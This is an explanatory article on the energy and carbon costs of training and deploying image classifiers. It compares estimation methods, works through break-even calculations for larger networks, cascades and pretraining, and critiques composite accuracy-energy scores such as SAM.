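Larger batches reduced energy per image at every image size. They raised the card's power draw slightly but shortened training by a larger proportion, because an epoch takes fewer steps and the computer spends less total time on the fixed work of starting them. The benefit was clearest with small images, where this fixed work is a larger part of each step.

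Batch size can have a much larger effect on bigger machines. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) analysed two ResNet training runs on a server with eight H100 graphics cards. With a batch size of 512, training took 26.8 hours and used 123 kWh. With a batch size of 4,096, it took 5.25 hours and used 30 kWh, although average power was 25% higher. The server drew 1.8 kilowatts even when idle, which over 26.8 hours comes to 48 kWh, more than the faster run used in total.

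A larger batch isn't always better, though, because it needs more memory and can change how many epochs a network takes to reach a given accuracy.

Software updates can change energy use even when a developer's code stays the same. Version 1.12 of PyTorch, a widely used training library, turned off a faster, less precise number format by default. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that earlier versions with default settings processed about 85% more images per joule. Capping the power of their two newest cards improved images per joule by only 4–5%.

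### Estimating energy without measuring a full run

Because energy depends on all these factors, estimating it from a few specifications is difficult. The ML CO2 Impact Calculator (MLCO2), a widely used online tool, assumes that a card draws its full thermal design power (TDP) throughout training:

E = t × P_TDP

E is energy and t is training time. The calculator described in *Green Algorithms* (2020) scales TDP by usage and adds the processor and main memory:

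E = t × (n_c × P_c × u_c + n_g × P_g × u_g + n_m × P_m) × PUE × k

The subscripts c, g and m stand for processor cores, graphics cards and gigabytes of memory. For each component, n is the number of units and P is the power per unit. Usage, u, is a fraction between 0 and 1. PUE is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity its computers use, and k is the number of identical runs. This method is attractive because users don't have to measure power themselves.

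For MobileNet V2 on the server, both methods misestimate the power draw. The RTX 3090 drew 149 watts on average, but MLCO2 would use the card's TDP of 350 watts, which is 2.3 times as much. Multiplying the TDP by the 23% usage gives about 80 watts, a little over half the measured power, because this method leaves out the power the card draws while it waits.

On the desktop, scaled TDP was too high instead of too low. Del Rey and colleagues warn that such errors can make the more efficient of two networks look like the less efficient one. Energy on the desktop also rose steeply above about 80% usage. The networks with the highest usage were also large ones, which do more arithmetic per image, so the rise doesn't prove that keeping a card busy wastes energy.

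Del Rey and colleagues propose two alternatives. Stable Training Epoch Projection (STEP) relies on the fact that epochs in one run take nearly the same time and that power soon settles down. In at least 90% of their runs, power was stable by the tenth epoch. STEP has a power version and an energy version:

STEP-P: E = P_w × t

STEP-E: E = E_w × s / w + E_u

P_w and E_w are the average power and total energy measured over w stable epochs, s is the number of stable epochs in the whole run, and E_u is the energy used before power settled.

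Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer plans 60 epochs of 100 seconds each. The first ten epochs use 140 kilojoules (kJ). The next five use 80 kJ, which is an average of 160 watts. The 50 epochs after the first ten are stable, so STEP-E gives 80 × 50 / 5 + 140 = 940 kJ. STEP-P gives 160 watts × 6,000 seconds = 960 kJ, which is higher because it assumes that the first ten epochs also drew 160 watts. If the card had a TDP of 300 watts, MLCO2 would give 300 watts × 6,000 seconds = 1,800 kJ.

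By the fifteenth epoch, the developer has used 220 kJ and can decide whether to continue training, which would use another 720 kJ. A developer who first trains only the top layers and then the whole network should project the energy use of each stage separately.

Pre-training Regression-based Estimation (PRE) needs no measurements from the new run. It uses a statistical model fitted to earlier runs. The model's inputs include the card's TDP and number of cores, the network's operation count, the image size and the batch size. PRE-P predicts average power, which the developer multiplies by the expected training time. PRE-E predicts energy per epoch, which the developer multiplies by the planned number of epochs.

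The table gives each method's error on the 30% of runs held back for testing. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives extra weight to large errors.

| Method | Needs measurements from the run? | RMSE (kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| MLCO2 | No | 185.39 |
| Green Algorithms | Only for usage | 159.83 |
| PRE-E | No | 58.98 |
| PRE-P | No | 30.36 |
| STEP-E | Yes | 7.97 |
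| STEP-P | Yes | 5.50 |

One epoch of VGG-16 on the server used about 9 kJ. MLCO2's typical error equaled the energy of about 20 such epochs, while the error of either STEP method was less than the energy of one. The ranking of the two STEP methods means little because it was reversed in the earlier version of the study, where STEP-E had the lower error.

The test was much easier for PRE than ordinary use would be. The held-back runs came from the same six networks and three machines as the runs used to fit the model. The researchers repeated most configurations up to 30 times, so unless they held back whole configurations, the fitting data included near-copies of many test runs. Three graphics cards are also too few to separate the effect of TDP from that of memory or core count. A better test would be to leave one machine or network out of the fitting data and then predict its energy use.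 Del Rey and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy on unfamiliar hardware or networks isn't guaranteed.

STEP has less of this problem because it measures the actual run, but it still relies on power draw stabilizing early in the run. All these methods also need the training time or the number of epochs. If a run takes 50% longer than planned, the energy estimate will be about a third too low even if the predicted power is accurate.

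Newkirk and colleagues found that TDP-based estimates are also unreliable for much larger machines, with errors of 27–37% for servers with eight H100 cards. The servers have a rated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, but the most demanding training run averaged 7.79 kilowatts. Counting only the graphics cards would underestimate that run's power, since eight cards with a TDP of 700 watts come to 5.6 kilowatts.

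The paper's own formula, based on the number of operations per training step, had an average error of about 11%. However, the final fit excluded the ResNet run with the small batch because its graphics cards were busy only 36% of the time. Excluding that run makes sense for predicting the power of large, well-tuned training runs, but small image classifiers often leave a card similarly idle, so the formula might be much less accurate for them.

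### Whether a more efficient card repays its manufacture

Measurements of training energy don't include the emissions from making the graphics card. López-Rauhut and colleagues estimated whether a more efficient card saves enough electricity to offset these emissions. They modelled a server that trains a ViT every day from 2021 to 2026, starting with an RTX 2080 Ti bought in 2019. In one scenario, the owner replaces this card with an RTX A6000 in 2021. In another, the owner also replaces the A6000 with an RTX 5000 Ada in 2024.

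The table gives total emissions from manufacturing and electricity, in kilograms of CO2 equivalent. It assumes that the original card starts out busy 90% of the time and that the number of images processed per day stays constant.

| Country | Keep the old card | Replace it once | Replace it twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 6,480 | 5,286 | 5,284 |
| Germany | 3,872 | 3,373 | 3,482 |
| Sweden | 1,161 | 1,370 | 1,589 |

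The first replacement offset its manufacturing emissions in Poland and Germany but not in Sweden, where electricity causes few emissions. The second barely changed total emissions in Poland and raised them in Germany and Sweden.

Buying the A6000 added 253 kilograms of manufacturing emissions and cut emissions from electricity by about 26%. It therefore lowered total emissions only if the server with the old card would have caused more than about 970 kilograms of emissions from electricity over the six years. With the old card busy only 30% of the time, the German server was almost exactly at this threshold, with total emissions of 1,956 kilograms without the new card and 1,958 with it.

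The researchers describe their manufacturing figures as rough orders of magnitude. They also assume that all the hardware reaches the end of its life in January 2027, so the card bought in 2024 has only three years to offset the emissions from its manufacture. The second replacement would look better if that card stayed in use until 2030.

Switching off a lightly used server when it was idle affected emissions more than buying a new card did. Leaving the German server on when it had no work added 1,257 kilograms of emissions, about five times those from making the A6000. Buying a whole new server with each card added even more, raising the total in the same light-use scenario from 1,956 to 4,506 kilograms. If the German laboratory bought the A6000 and then kept it busy 90% of the time, the extra use would raise emissions to about 8,300 kilograms.

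New hardware also looks better on carbon than on other environmental measures. Manufacturing it used at least a thousand times as much water as producing the electricity, after adjusting for local scarcity. Depletion of minerals and metals rose by 10% with one new card and 19% with two, and no saving in electricity could offset the increase.

A laboratory that already owns a modest desktop card can save energy by training small networks on it, but the saving is far too small to justify buying one for that purpose. MobileNet V2 used about 0.06 joules less per image on the desktop than on the server. Assuming that making a new desktop card causes the same emissions as making the A6000, and that electricity causes 400 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour, the card would have to process about 37 billion images to offset its manufacturing emissions, or roughly 1.6 million passes through the chess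 training set.

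## When a gain in accuracy repays its energy

A larger classifier pays for itself if the errors it avoids are worth more than its extra electricity. In symbols, it pays if

N × d × v > p × (R × ΔE + N × Δe)

- N is the number of images the classifier will label over its working life.
- d is the difference between the two networks' error rates, so N × d is the number of errors avoided.
- v is the value of avoiding one error, in money.
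- p is the price of a kilowatt-hour.
- R is the number of training runs.
- ΔE is the extra energy of one training run, in kilowatt-hours.
- Δe is the extra energy needed to classify one image, in kilowatt-hours.

Dividing both sides by N × d gives the value per error above which the larger network pays:

v > p × (R × ΔE / N + Δe) / d

As N grows, the training energy is spread over more images and adds less to the threshold. The energy used to classify each image stays the same, so the threshold can never fall below p × Δe / d. If avoiding an error is worth less than that, the larger network won't repay its energy cost, however many images it classifies. The examples below assume an electricity price of 30 euro cents per kilowatt-hour.

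### A thousand games of chess

In the earlier version of the study by del Rey and colleagues, VGG-16 used 0.25 joules more per training image than MobileNet V2 on the server. Over an assumed 100 epochs on the 23,807 training images, ΔE is about 0.17 kWh, or 5 cents' worth of electricity.

VGG-16 made at least one fewer error per 100 squares, or about 100 fewer on the 10,203 test squares. If avoiding each error were worth 0.05 cents, that would cover the cost of the training energy even if nobody used the network again.

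Using a trained classifier also takes energy, which Del Rey and colleagues did not measure. A forward pass takes about a third of the operations of a full training step, which suggests that VGG-16 uses an extra 0.08 joules per image. But a program that classifies a few pictures at a time uses a graphics card less efficiently, so a cautious guess is 0.25 joules, the same extra energy as in a training step. Reading 1,000 games of 80 positions each means classifying 5.12 million squares. For this, VGG-16 would use 0.36 kWh more than MobileNet V2 and avoid about 51,000 errors. Including training, the extra electricity costs 16 cents, or 0.0003 cents per avoided error. If the chess program caught 99% of misread squares by checking for illegal positions, the cost per avoided error would rise a hundredfold, to 0.03 cents.

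This seems to contradict del Rey and colleagues, who judged the gain in F1 negligible next to an 80% saving in energy. But they compared percentages, and 80% of a very small amount of electricity is still very small. Counting thousands of developers instead of one doesn't change the comparison, because it multiplies the errors avoided through higher accuracy as well as the energy saved by forgoing it.

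The reply is more convincing for networks that nobody deploys. A researcher may train hundreds of networks and run each once on a test set, where avoiding an error helps no one directly. *Green AI* makes a similar distinction between developing a model, where efficient training saves more, and running it in production, where efficient inference can matter more.

### Ten billion photographs

Now suppose, with invented numbers, that a photo service is considering a much larger network that makes one fewer error per 1,000 images. Developing it takes 50 training runs, each using 100 kWh more than a run of the smaller network. Classifying an image takes an extra 20 joules, which is realistic for a very large network. Desislavov and colleagues list EfficientNet-L2 at 1,040 GFLOPs per image, which would take about 21 joules on an A100 drawing 400 watts and running at its peak 32-bit speed.

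| Images classified | Extra training energy (kWh) | Extra inference energy (kWh) | Errors avoided | Break-even value per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5,000 | 6 | 1,000 | €1.50 |
| 100 million | 5,000 | 556 | 100,000 | 1.7 cents |
| 10 billion | 5,000 | 55,556 | 10 million | 0.18 cents |

Beyond 900 million images, inference accounts for more of the extra energy than training does. At 10 billion images, its share is 92%, so halving the training energy would have little effect on the decision. The threshold is by then close to its minimum of 0.17 cents.

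If an employee has to correct each wrong label, taking ten seconds at a wage of 18 euros an hour, an error costs 5 cents. The larger network then pays for itself after classifying about 31 million images. If the labels only help people search their holiday pictures, and most wrong labels go unnoticed, an error might well cost less than 0.17 cents. The service should then keep the smaller network, even with 10 billion images to classify.

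The result is very sensitive to d. If the larger network avoids one error per 2,000 images rather than one per 1,000, every threshold in the table doubles. These rates are hard to tell apart, since a test set of 10,000 images would contain only five or ten of the avoided errors.

### What an error is worth

The value of an error is usually the least certain number in the rule. If someone will notice the error, the cost of correcting it is a reasonable first estimate. Otherwise, the estimate is the chance that the error causes harm multiplied by the cost of that harm. For example, if one in 10,000 wrong labels leads to a 100-euro loss, each wrong label costs 1 cent on average.

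Some errors also do more harm than others. In cancer screening, a false alarm may waste a doctor's time, while a missed tumour may lead to a death. For such tasks, N × (m × v_m + f × v_f) should replace N × d × v, where m is the reduction in misses per image, f is the reduction in false alarms per image, and v_m and v_f are their values. Suppose a larger network raises 30 fewer false alarms per 10,000 scans but misses one more tumour. It makes 29 fewer errors, but if a false alarm costs 50 euros and a miss costs 20,000, switching to it loses 18,500 euros, even with free electricity. Its developers might fix this by lowering the score at which it reports a tumour, so a fair comparison sets that cut-off separately for each network.

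The electricity price p leaves out most of the harm from emissions, but a carbon price can be added to account for it. At 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, a carbon price of 100 euros per tonne adds 4 cents per kilowatt-hour to p and raises every threshold by 13%. A carbon price of 1,000 euros per tonne would multiply the thresholds by 2.3, which could change the answer for the photo service but is very unlikely to change it for the chess program.

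Electricity may also be only a small part of the cost of a larger network, which can need a more expensive card or occupy a shared one that other people are waiting for. For a university group with a single card, the main drawback of a longer run is that it leaves less time for other experiments. This is a large part of what worries supporters of Green AI, and the rule leaves it out unless p includes the price of computing time.

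If a larger network takes too long to answer, it may be useless in a car, however accurate it is. A developer can also put off the larger network and wait for a more efficient one. Desislavov and colleagues observe that a couple of years after a record-setting model, another usually reaches similar accuracy with far fewer operations. They also cite an OpenAI finding that training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation in 2020 than seven years earlier, so the computation needed halved about every 15 months.

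Waiting costs money because the errors continue in the meantime. If the photo service classifies its 10 billion images over two years and each error costs 5 cents, the avoidable errors made during a 15-month wait would cost about 312,000 euros, while halving the extra energy would save about 9,000 euros. Waiting makes more sense when the value of an error is close to the threshold, because little is lost either way.

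### Which training runs count

R should include every run that the choice of network causes, and most of these runs never appear in a paper. *Green AI* treats the computation needed for a result as proportional to E × D × H, where E is the computation per example, D is the number of examples and H is the number of experiments. Here, E and D are part of ΔE, along with the number of epochs, and H is part of R. Schwartz and his co-authors note that papers often underreport the number of experiments.

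H can be large. In one example, researchers at DeepMind tried 1,500 combinations of settings for a single language model. Trying that many with both networks on the chess squares would raise the extra energy for VGG-16 from 0.17 to 248 kWh, which costs 74 euros. That is about 74 cents for each of the 100 errors avoided on the test set, instead of 0.05 cents. The search would still be easy to justify for a program with many users.

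Failed runs use electricity too. Del Rey and colleagues started with 1,630 runs and kept 1,365, discarding the 16% that had failed, had missing values or were too short for their measurements. Some of the discarded runs had probably trained good networks. If one run in six fails, a developer who needs ten good ones should expect to start twelve.

Retraining can add more training runs than tuning does. A shop that retrains its classifier every month for five years does 60 runs after development ends. A classifier for stars, whose appearance doesn't change, might need no retraining.

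When the two networks need different numbers of runs, the difference between their total training energies replaces R × ΔE. Either network may need more runs, because a large one may need more tuning and a small one with erratic scores may need several attempts to get a good result. *Green AI* also cites evidence that performance grows only logarithmically with the number of experiments, so the first few trials probably bring most of the benefit. Before moving to a larger network, a developer could tune the smaller one with some of the extra energy.

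The rule also applies partway through a training run. Del Rey and colleagues suggest projecting the energy needed to finish training and comparing it with the expected improvement. Suppose the remaining epochs would use 50 kWh, costing 15 euros, and would probably avoid one more error per 10,000 images. For a classifier that will label 10 million images, that is 1,000 fewer errors, so finishing the run pays if avoiding an error is worth more than 1.5 cents. The energy already used doesn't count, because stopping can't recover it.

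### Sharing the energy of pretraining

Pretraining often uses the largest share of training energy, including over 90% for BEiT and MAE, so counting it can determine whether a gain in accuracy justifies the energy used. Gowda and colleagues report that pretraining a ViT-B (the medium-sized Vision Transformer) improved its performance by 6% over training from scratch but used ten times the electricity. They ask whether such a gain is worth it.

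Pretraining often won't repay its energy for one user, but it can lower the total energy if enough users share the pretrained network. If training from scratch takes 1 unit of electricity, pretraining and fine-tuning together take 10. Gowda and colleagues note that the pretrained network needs fewer epochs on the final task, but they give no separate figure for this fine-tuning. Assuming it takes half a unit, pretraining takes 9.5 units. The total for k users sharing the network is then 9.5 + 0.5k units, compared with k units if everyone trained from scratch. The two totals are equal at 19 users. With 100 users, sharing takes 59.5 units instead of 100, and everyone also gets a more accurate network.

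The calculation assumes that each user would otherwise have trained on a dataset as large as ImageNet. Training from scratch on 5,000 pictures would have used far less electricity, so it would take many more such users to break even. The developers also have to release the weights so that others can reuse them. Gowda and colleagues' ViT had been pretrained on JFT, Google's private dataset, and they question whether it is fair to compare networks on gains from data that others can't obtain.

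The dispute is mostly about how to divide a model's pretraining energy among its many users. When a developer chooses between two networks whose weights are already public, the electricity for pretraining both has already been used. On one view, the developer's share is therefore zero, and the rule should include only the energy for fine-tuning and inference. This is the standard treatment of sunk costs, and it is right for that decision.

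If every user counts the pretraining energy as zero, nobody accounts for it. Laboratories train new models partly because people used the last ones, so each download makes the next pretraining run a little more likely. This argues for assigning every user an average share of the energy. One training run of the largest DINOv3 model took about 47 MWh, or roughly 14,000 euros' worth of electricity at the price assumed here. For a user who classifies 1 million images and avoids 10,000 errors thanks to the model, the pretraining adds 14 cents to the break-even value of an error if 10 users share it equally, and 0.014 cents if 10,000 do.

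Equal shares may not be fair, since one user may classify a thousand images and another a billion. Sharing by use would fix that, but nobody knows how often people run a model they have downloaded, and many never run it. The size of each share also depends on whether the total includes failed experiments. The whole DINOv3 project emitted 2,600 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The model would need almost 40 million users for an equal share of that to be as small as the emissions from VGG-16's extra 0.17 kWh on the chess squares.

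The laboratory's decision is simpler in principle, because before pretraining it has not yet used any of the energy. It should add up the errors that all expected users would avoid and compare their value with the energy of the whole project. It has to guess the number of users, and it has an obvious reason to guess high. However people divide the energy, they should do so consistently, because if a laboratory reports the full total and its users also report their shares, the same electricity is counted twice.

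### Energy in use

In Gowda and colleagues' graph of BEiT and MAE, the electricity for inference is too small to see because they counted only the inference done in testing. For outlining objects in the ADE20K dataset, their MAE model used 1,903 kWh in training and 0.036 kWh in testing. If the test was one pass through the dataset's 2,000 validation pictures, inference would use as much electricity as training after a little over 100 million pictures, which a popular service could process quickly.

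A network that takes more energy to train than another can take less energy to run. Gowda and colleagues measured this for networks that recognise actions in video clips from the Kinetics-400 dataset.

| Network | Accuracy | Training electricity (kWh) | Test electricity (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, an older convolutional network | 73.8% | 137 | 1.56 |
| UniFormerV2, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 83.4% | 1,467 | 0.23 |

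UniFormerV2 used 1,330 kWh more than I3D in training but 1.33 kWh less on each pass through the test clips. After about 1,000 passes, or some 20 million clips, it would have used less electricity in total, so the extra training energy would be justified even if its greater accuracy had no value. The lower test energy is surprising because UniFormerV2's listed operation count is 55 times as high as I3D's, and Gowda and colleagues don't explain it. I3D's testing procedure may process many more segments of each video, so anyone relying on this saving would need to measure both networks in their own program.

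Extra training can also raise accuracy without changing inference. Desislavov and colleagues list two versions of EfficientNet-B1 that both need 1.40 GFLOPs per image. The ordinary version reached 79.1% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, and NoisyStudent-B1, which was trained with additional data, reached 81.5%. Because Δe is zero, the threshold falls toward zero as the network classifies more images. If the additional training used 1,000 kWh, a number invented for this example, the electricity would cost 0.0125 cents per avoided error over 100 million images.

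Yang and Adámek (2024) provide the broadest evidence on networks that do differ in size. In *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy*, they analysed the inference energy of 1,200 ImageNet classifiers and found that gains in accuracy diminish steeply as energy rises. Yang and Armour (2025) report the same finding in *The Hidden Joules*, also from 1,200 models. The two abstracts are nearly identical, so the papers are best treated as one body of evidence. According to the plain-language summary of *The Hidden Joules*, newer models are often slightly more accurate but tend to use much more energy.

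In exponential growth, each equal step in accuracy multiplies the energy by the same factor, while in double-exponential growth the factor increases with each step. Suppose going from 75% to 80% accuracy doubles the energy, going from 80% to 85% multiplies it by 4, and going from 85% to 90% multiplies it by 16. A network that uses 0.1 joules per image at 75% then needs 0.2 joules at 80%, 0.8 at 85% and 12.8 at 90%. Each step avoids 5 errors per 100 images, so the extra energy per avoided error is 2 joules for the first step, 12 for the second and 240 for the third.

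The last step takes 240 joules per avoided error, 120 times as much as the first, but that much electricity costs only 0.002 cents. Steep diminishing returns therefore don't show that a further point of accuracy isn't worth its energy, and for many tasks it plainly is. Diminishing returns matter most where avoiding an error is worth almost nothing, or where a classifier is already so accurate that a huge increase in energy removes only one error in many thousands.

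The energy per image also depends on how people run the network. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, tested 46 generative AI models in 1,858 configurations on Nvidia's H100 and B200 cards. Differences in GPU utilization alone could change the energy three- to fivefold. Classifiers are much smaller, so they are probably even more likely to leave a large card partly idle. When a camera sends one picture a minute to a server that is always on, the server uses nearly all its electricity while waiting, so a larger network adds little to the total. A service that fills its cards with large batches uses much less energy per image, but most of that energy depends on the network.

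For a busy service, Δe sets the minimum threshold, so measuring it for a few minutes on the actual system is more useful than estimating training energy precisely. Parameter and operation counts cannot replace this measurement, as *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance* (2026) also finds.

### Sending only the hard images to the large network

Most images in a typical stream are easy, and both networks classify them correctly. A cascade takes advantage of this by running the small network on every image and passing on only those where its confidence is low. If a share h of the images goes to the large network, the average energy per image is

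e_S + h × e_L

where e_S and e_L are the energies of the small and large networks. The cascade uses less than the large network alone as long as h is below 1 − e_S / e_L.

For the photo service, suppose the small network uses 1 joule per image and the large one 21. If the cascade passes 20% of the images to the large network, it uses 5.2 joules per image on average, a quarter of what the large network would use alone. Suppose it also keeps 90% of the improvement, so it avoids 9 errors per 10,000 images instead of 10. If we ignore training, the cascade is worth using over the small network when avoiding an error is worth more than 0.04 cents, compared with 0.17 cents for the large network alone. Switching from the cascade to the large network would use 15.8 more joules per image and avoid one more error per 10,000 images, which is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth more than 1.3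 cents. So the cascade is the best choice for any value between 0.04 and 1.3 cents. Because it needs both networks, the training term has to include all of the large network's training energy, not just the difference between the two networks.

Routing is an alternative in which a separate small program, the router, processes each image first and sends it to only one network. This avoids running the small network on hard images, but the router has to predict which images are hard before either network has run on them.

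Cruciani and Verdecchia (2025), in *Choosing to Be Green*, tested both methods on 1,797 handwritten digits of 8 × 8 pixels. The small model was a decision tree, which classifies a picture through a short series of yes-or-no tests on its pixels, and the large one was a neural network with five hidden layers. The cascade used the tree's answer when the tree's confidence was at least 80%. To train the router, they labelled each validation picture with the network if only the network classified it correctly, and with the tree otherwise. The energy figures come from CodeCarbon and cover the whole test set, about 360 pictures.

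| Method | Share handled by the tree | Accuracy | Energy (microwatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree only | 100% | 73% | 0.13 |
| Neural network only | 0% | 98% | 40.80 |
| Cascade | 65% | 92% | 32.12 |
| Routing | 62% | 88% | 30.83 |

The cascade saved 21% of the neural network's energy and kept about 95% of its accuracy, while routing saved 24% and kept about 90%. The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 25% and accuracy of up to 95%, but neither method achieved both.

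These savings are smaller than the shares suggest. If the neural network's energy were proportional to the number of pictures it handled, the cascade would have used about 14 microwatt-hours instead of 32. The difference is probably because each call to the neural network takes some fixed amount of energy, however many pictures it contains. Roughly 25 microwatt-hours per call would fit both results fairly well. A real image classifier does far more arithmetic per picture, so a cascade could save a larger share of its energy.

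The cascade lowered accuracy from 98% to 92%, which means about four times as many errors, or roughly 20 more on the test set. It saved 8.68 microwatt-hours, or about 0.4 per extra error. That amount of electricity is worth about a hundred-millionth of a cent, which would almost never justify an extra mistake. Cruciani and Verdecchia present the experiment only as a proof of concept, and the decision tree in their cascade is much weaker than MobileNet V2 would be. A stricter confidence threshold would also have sent more pictures to the neural network and reduced the errors.

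A cascade's accuracy depends on how reliable the small model's confidence scores are. If the small model assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, the cascade does not pass the image to the large one. Developers should therefore check how often the small model's confident answers are wrong, especially on kinds of images that were rare in training.

Cruciani and Verdecchia also point out practical drawbacks. A server that can't keep both models in memory has to load one whenever it switches, which may use more energy than the small model saves. Someone has to monitor, update and test two models instead of one. And some tasks have few easy images. If the small network in the photo example were confident about only 4% of the images, the cascade would use 21.2 joules per image, slightly more than running the large network on every image.

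## Scores that combine accuracy and energy

A break-even calculation needs an estimate of what an avoided error is worth, which many researchers don't have. Some of them instead combine accuracy and energy into a single number for each network, called a composite score. Every such score has an exchange rate, the amount of extra energy that cancels out one extra point of accuracy. Few papers state their rate, and some rates are so strict that even perfect accuracy could not make up for a modest rise in energy.

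In *Performance is not All You Need*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of GcViT on a tenth of ImageNet with an RTX 4090 card. GcViT-tiny reached 89.03% accuracy using 0.4561 kWh, and GcViT-base reached 90.40% using 1.4348 kWh. The larger network used 3.1 times as much energy and made one-eighth fewer errors. At 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs 29 cents.

The table gives six scores for this pair. The FMS and ASC values are as published, and the others are calculated from the accuracy and energy figures.

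| Score | GcViT-tiny | GcViT-base | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy / kWh | 1.95 | 0.63 | tiny |
| Sustainability Index | 1.40 | 0.79 | tiny |
| Kappa–Energy Index | about 1.95 | about 0.63 | tiny |
| SAM, energy in kilowatt-hours | −8.20 | 19.25 | base |
| SAM, energy in watt-hours | 1.05 | 0.96 | tiny |
| FMS | 0.78 | 0.40 or 0.27 | tiny |
| ASC | 0.84 | 0.77 | tiny |

### Performance divided by energy

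The simplest score is a ratio:

score = accuracy / energy

The ratio of accuracy to energy comes from the Low-Power Image Recognition Challenge, described by Alyamkin, Ardi and colleagues in *Low-Power Computer Vision* (2019). Each team's system had ten minutes to find the objects in up to 20,000 photographs. The organisers divided its mean average precision, a detection score between 0 and 1, by the watt-hours it used. They had phones and drones in mind, which are limited by their batteries. Xu and colleagues later used the same ratio for training classifiers, and *Performance and Energy Trade-Off Analysis of Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2026) divides F1 by energy to compare networks that recognise plant diseases.

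Under this ratio, a model that uses 1% more energy needs at least 1% higher accuracy, in relative terms, to keep its score from falling. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so improving an already accurate model can offset only a small increase in energy. A perfect classifier would be 1.12 times as accurate as GcViT-tiny, so it would score lower if it used more than 12% more energy. GcViT-base would need an accuracy of 280% to match GcViT-tiny's score.

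In the plant-disease experiment, ten simulated devices trained on separate sets of leaf pictures, and a server merged the results. The best ResNet-50 set-up reached an F1 of 0.906 using 575 watt-hours. MobileNetV3-Large, with a different merging method, reached 0.858 using 143. Its score, F1 divided by watt-hours, is 3.8 times as high, although its F1 is 4.8 points lower and the energy it saves costs about 13 cents. The published scores are also rounded to 0.002 for all three ResNet-50 set-ups, even though the best unrounded score is about 50% higher than the worst.

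The ratio can also rank a useless model first. On a balanced two-class task, a program that always answers "positive" has an F1 of 0.67. If it uses a millionth of a kilowatt-hour, its score is about 670,000, compared with 1.95 for GcViT-tiny. Yang and Adámek give a similar example of a model that labels every ImageNet picture "goldfish", and suggest using the ratio only for models above a minimum accuracy.

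Training for less time usually raises the ratio too. Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher (2024), in *A framework for measuring the training efficiency of a neural architecture*, trained five widths of LeNet on handwritten digits. The widest reached 99.4% accuracy after 50 epochs. After only 4 epochs it had 97.5% accuracy, about four times as many errors, but its score was 6.5 times as high. It ranked last of the five when all trained for 50 epochs, and first when training stopped at a set accuracy.

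When two networks have similar scores, noise in the energy readings can determine which ranks higher. Xu and colleagues' readings for VGG16 and VGG19 on CIFAR-10 were so noisy that VGG19 scored higher in two data centres and VGG16 in a third.

The Sustainability Index adds exponents to the ratio:

SI = performance^α × (1 / energy)^β, with α + β = 1

Li and colleagues, who take it from a 2023 review by Fan, Yan and Wen, set both exponents to 0.5. The index is then the square root of the simple ratio and always ranks networks in the same order. Unequal exponents do change the exchange rate, but for GcViT-base to come out ahead, α would have to be above 0.987. *Full-Cycle Energy Consumption Benchmark for Low-Carbon Computer Vision* (2021) uses a related score called Greeness:

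Greeness = accuracy^τ / (number of uses × energy per use + training energy)

This score has the advantage of counting inference energy, so the ranking can change with how heavily people use the network. The exponent τ determines how much a loss of accuracy matters. If we count only training energy, τ would have to exceed 75 to put GcViT-base first.

*Towards an Energy Consumption Index for Deep Learning Models* replaces accuracy with Cohen's kappa:

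Kappa–Energy Index = kappa / energy in kWh

Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, the program that always answers "positive" scores zero. This keeps such programs from ranking first, but weak models still can. In Cruciani and Verdecchia's test on handwritten digits, the decision tree's kappa is 0.70 and the neural network's is 0.98, but the tree used so little energy that its index is about 225 times as high as the network's.

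The index also depends on how researchers measure energy. If a software tracker reads 25% below a hardware meter, the same training run gets an index one-third higher. On one of the two cards in that study, raising the batch size from 32 to 64 lowered the index of all six networks by 1% to 18%. Two published values are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same kind of meter, card and settings.

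### SAM and the choice of unit

Gowda and colleagues wanted a score that penalises electricity but still rewards a network for being very accurate. Their Sustainable-Accuracy Metric (SAM) is

SAM = 5 × accuracy⁵ / log₁₀(electricity in kWh)

The fifth power gives later gains more weight because they are harder to achieve. The logarithm shrinks large differences in electricity use, including those caused by different graphics cards.

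SAM penalizes large training runs much less than the simple ratio does. On Kinetics-400, UniFormerV2 reached 83.4% accuracy with 1,467 kWh, and TSM, an older network, reached 74.1% with 125 kWh. The simple ratio is ten times as high for TSM, but SAM is higher for UniFormerV2 (0.637 against 0.533). The version of UniFormerV2 pretrained with CLIP used about 6,200 kWh more and gained one percentage point, but its SAM is lower, at 0.552. To match the first version's SAM, it would have needed about 86.9% accuracy, a gain of one point for every additional 1,800 kWh or slightly less.

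The more energy a network already uses, the smaller the accuracy gain needed to offset a tenfold increase. For a network with 80% accuracy, going from 10 to 100 kWh doubles the logarithm, so accuracy has to reach 91.9% to keep the same score. Starting again from 80%, going from 100 to 1,000 kWh requires only 86.8%, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 kWh requires 84.7%. This lower requirement for heavy users is odd in a score meant to discourage heavy use.

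SAM doesn't work for networks trained with 1 kWh or less. It divides by the logarithm of the energy, which is zero at 1 kWh, so SAM has no value there. Below 1 kWh the logarithm is negative, and so is SAM, although Gowda and colleagues state that it never is. A network with 90% accuracy scores about 683 at 1.01 kWh and about −676 at 0.99 kWh. Below 1 kWh, a more accurate network also scores lower than a less accurate one that used the same energy. The problem didn't affect their segmentation and video networks, which all took at least 27 kWh to train.

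GcViT-tiny used less than 1 kWh and GcViT-base used more, which is why tiny scores −8.20 and base 19.25. Switching to watt-hours adds 3 to both logarithms and reverses the order, with tiny scoring about 1.05 and base 0.96. In joules the two are almost tied at 0.450, and in millijoules base is ahead again. The order therefore depends on the unit of energy, even though the networks and the electricity they used are the same in every case.

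The constants also aren't based on any estimate of what accuracy is worth, and Gowda and colleagues acknowledge that these values have no intrinsic meaning. They report that MobileNet V2 always had the highest SAM until they raised the exponent to 5, which put EfficientNet V2 first. The multiplier of 5 changes the range of scores from 0.111–0.185 to 0.555–0.925 but doesn't affect the ranking.

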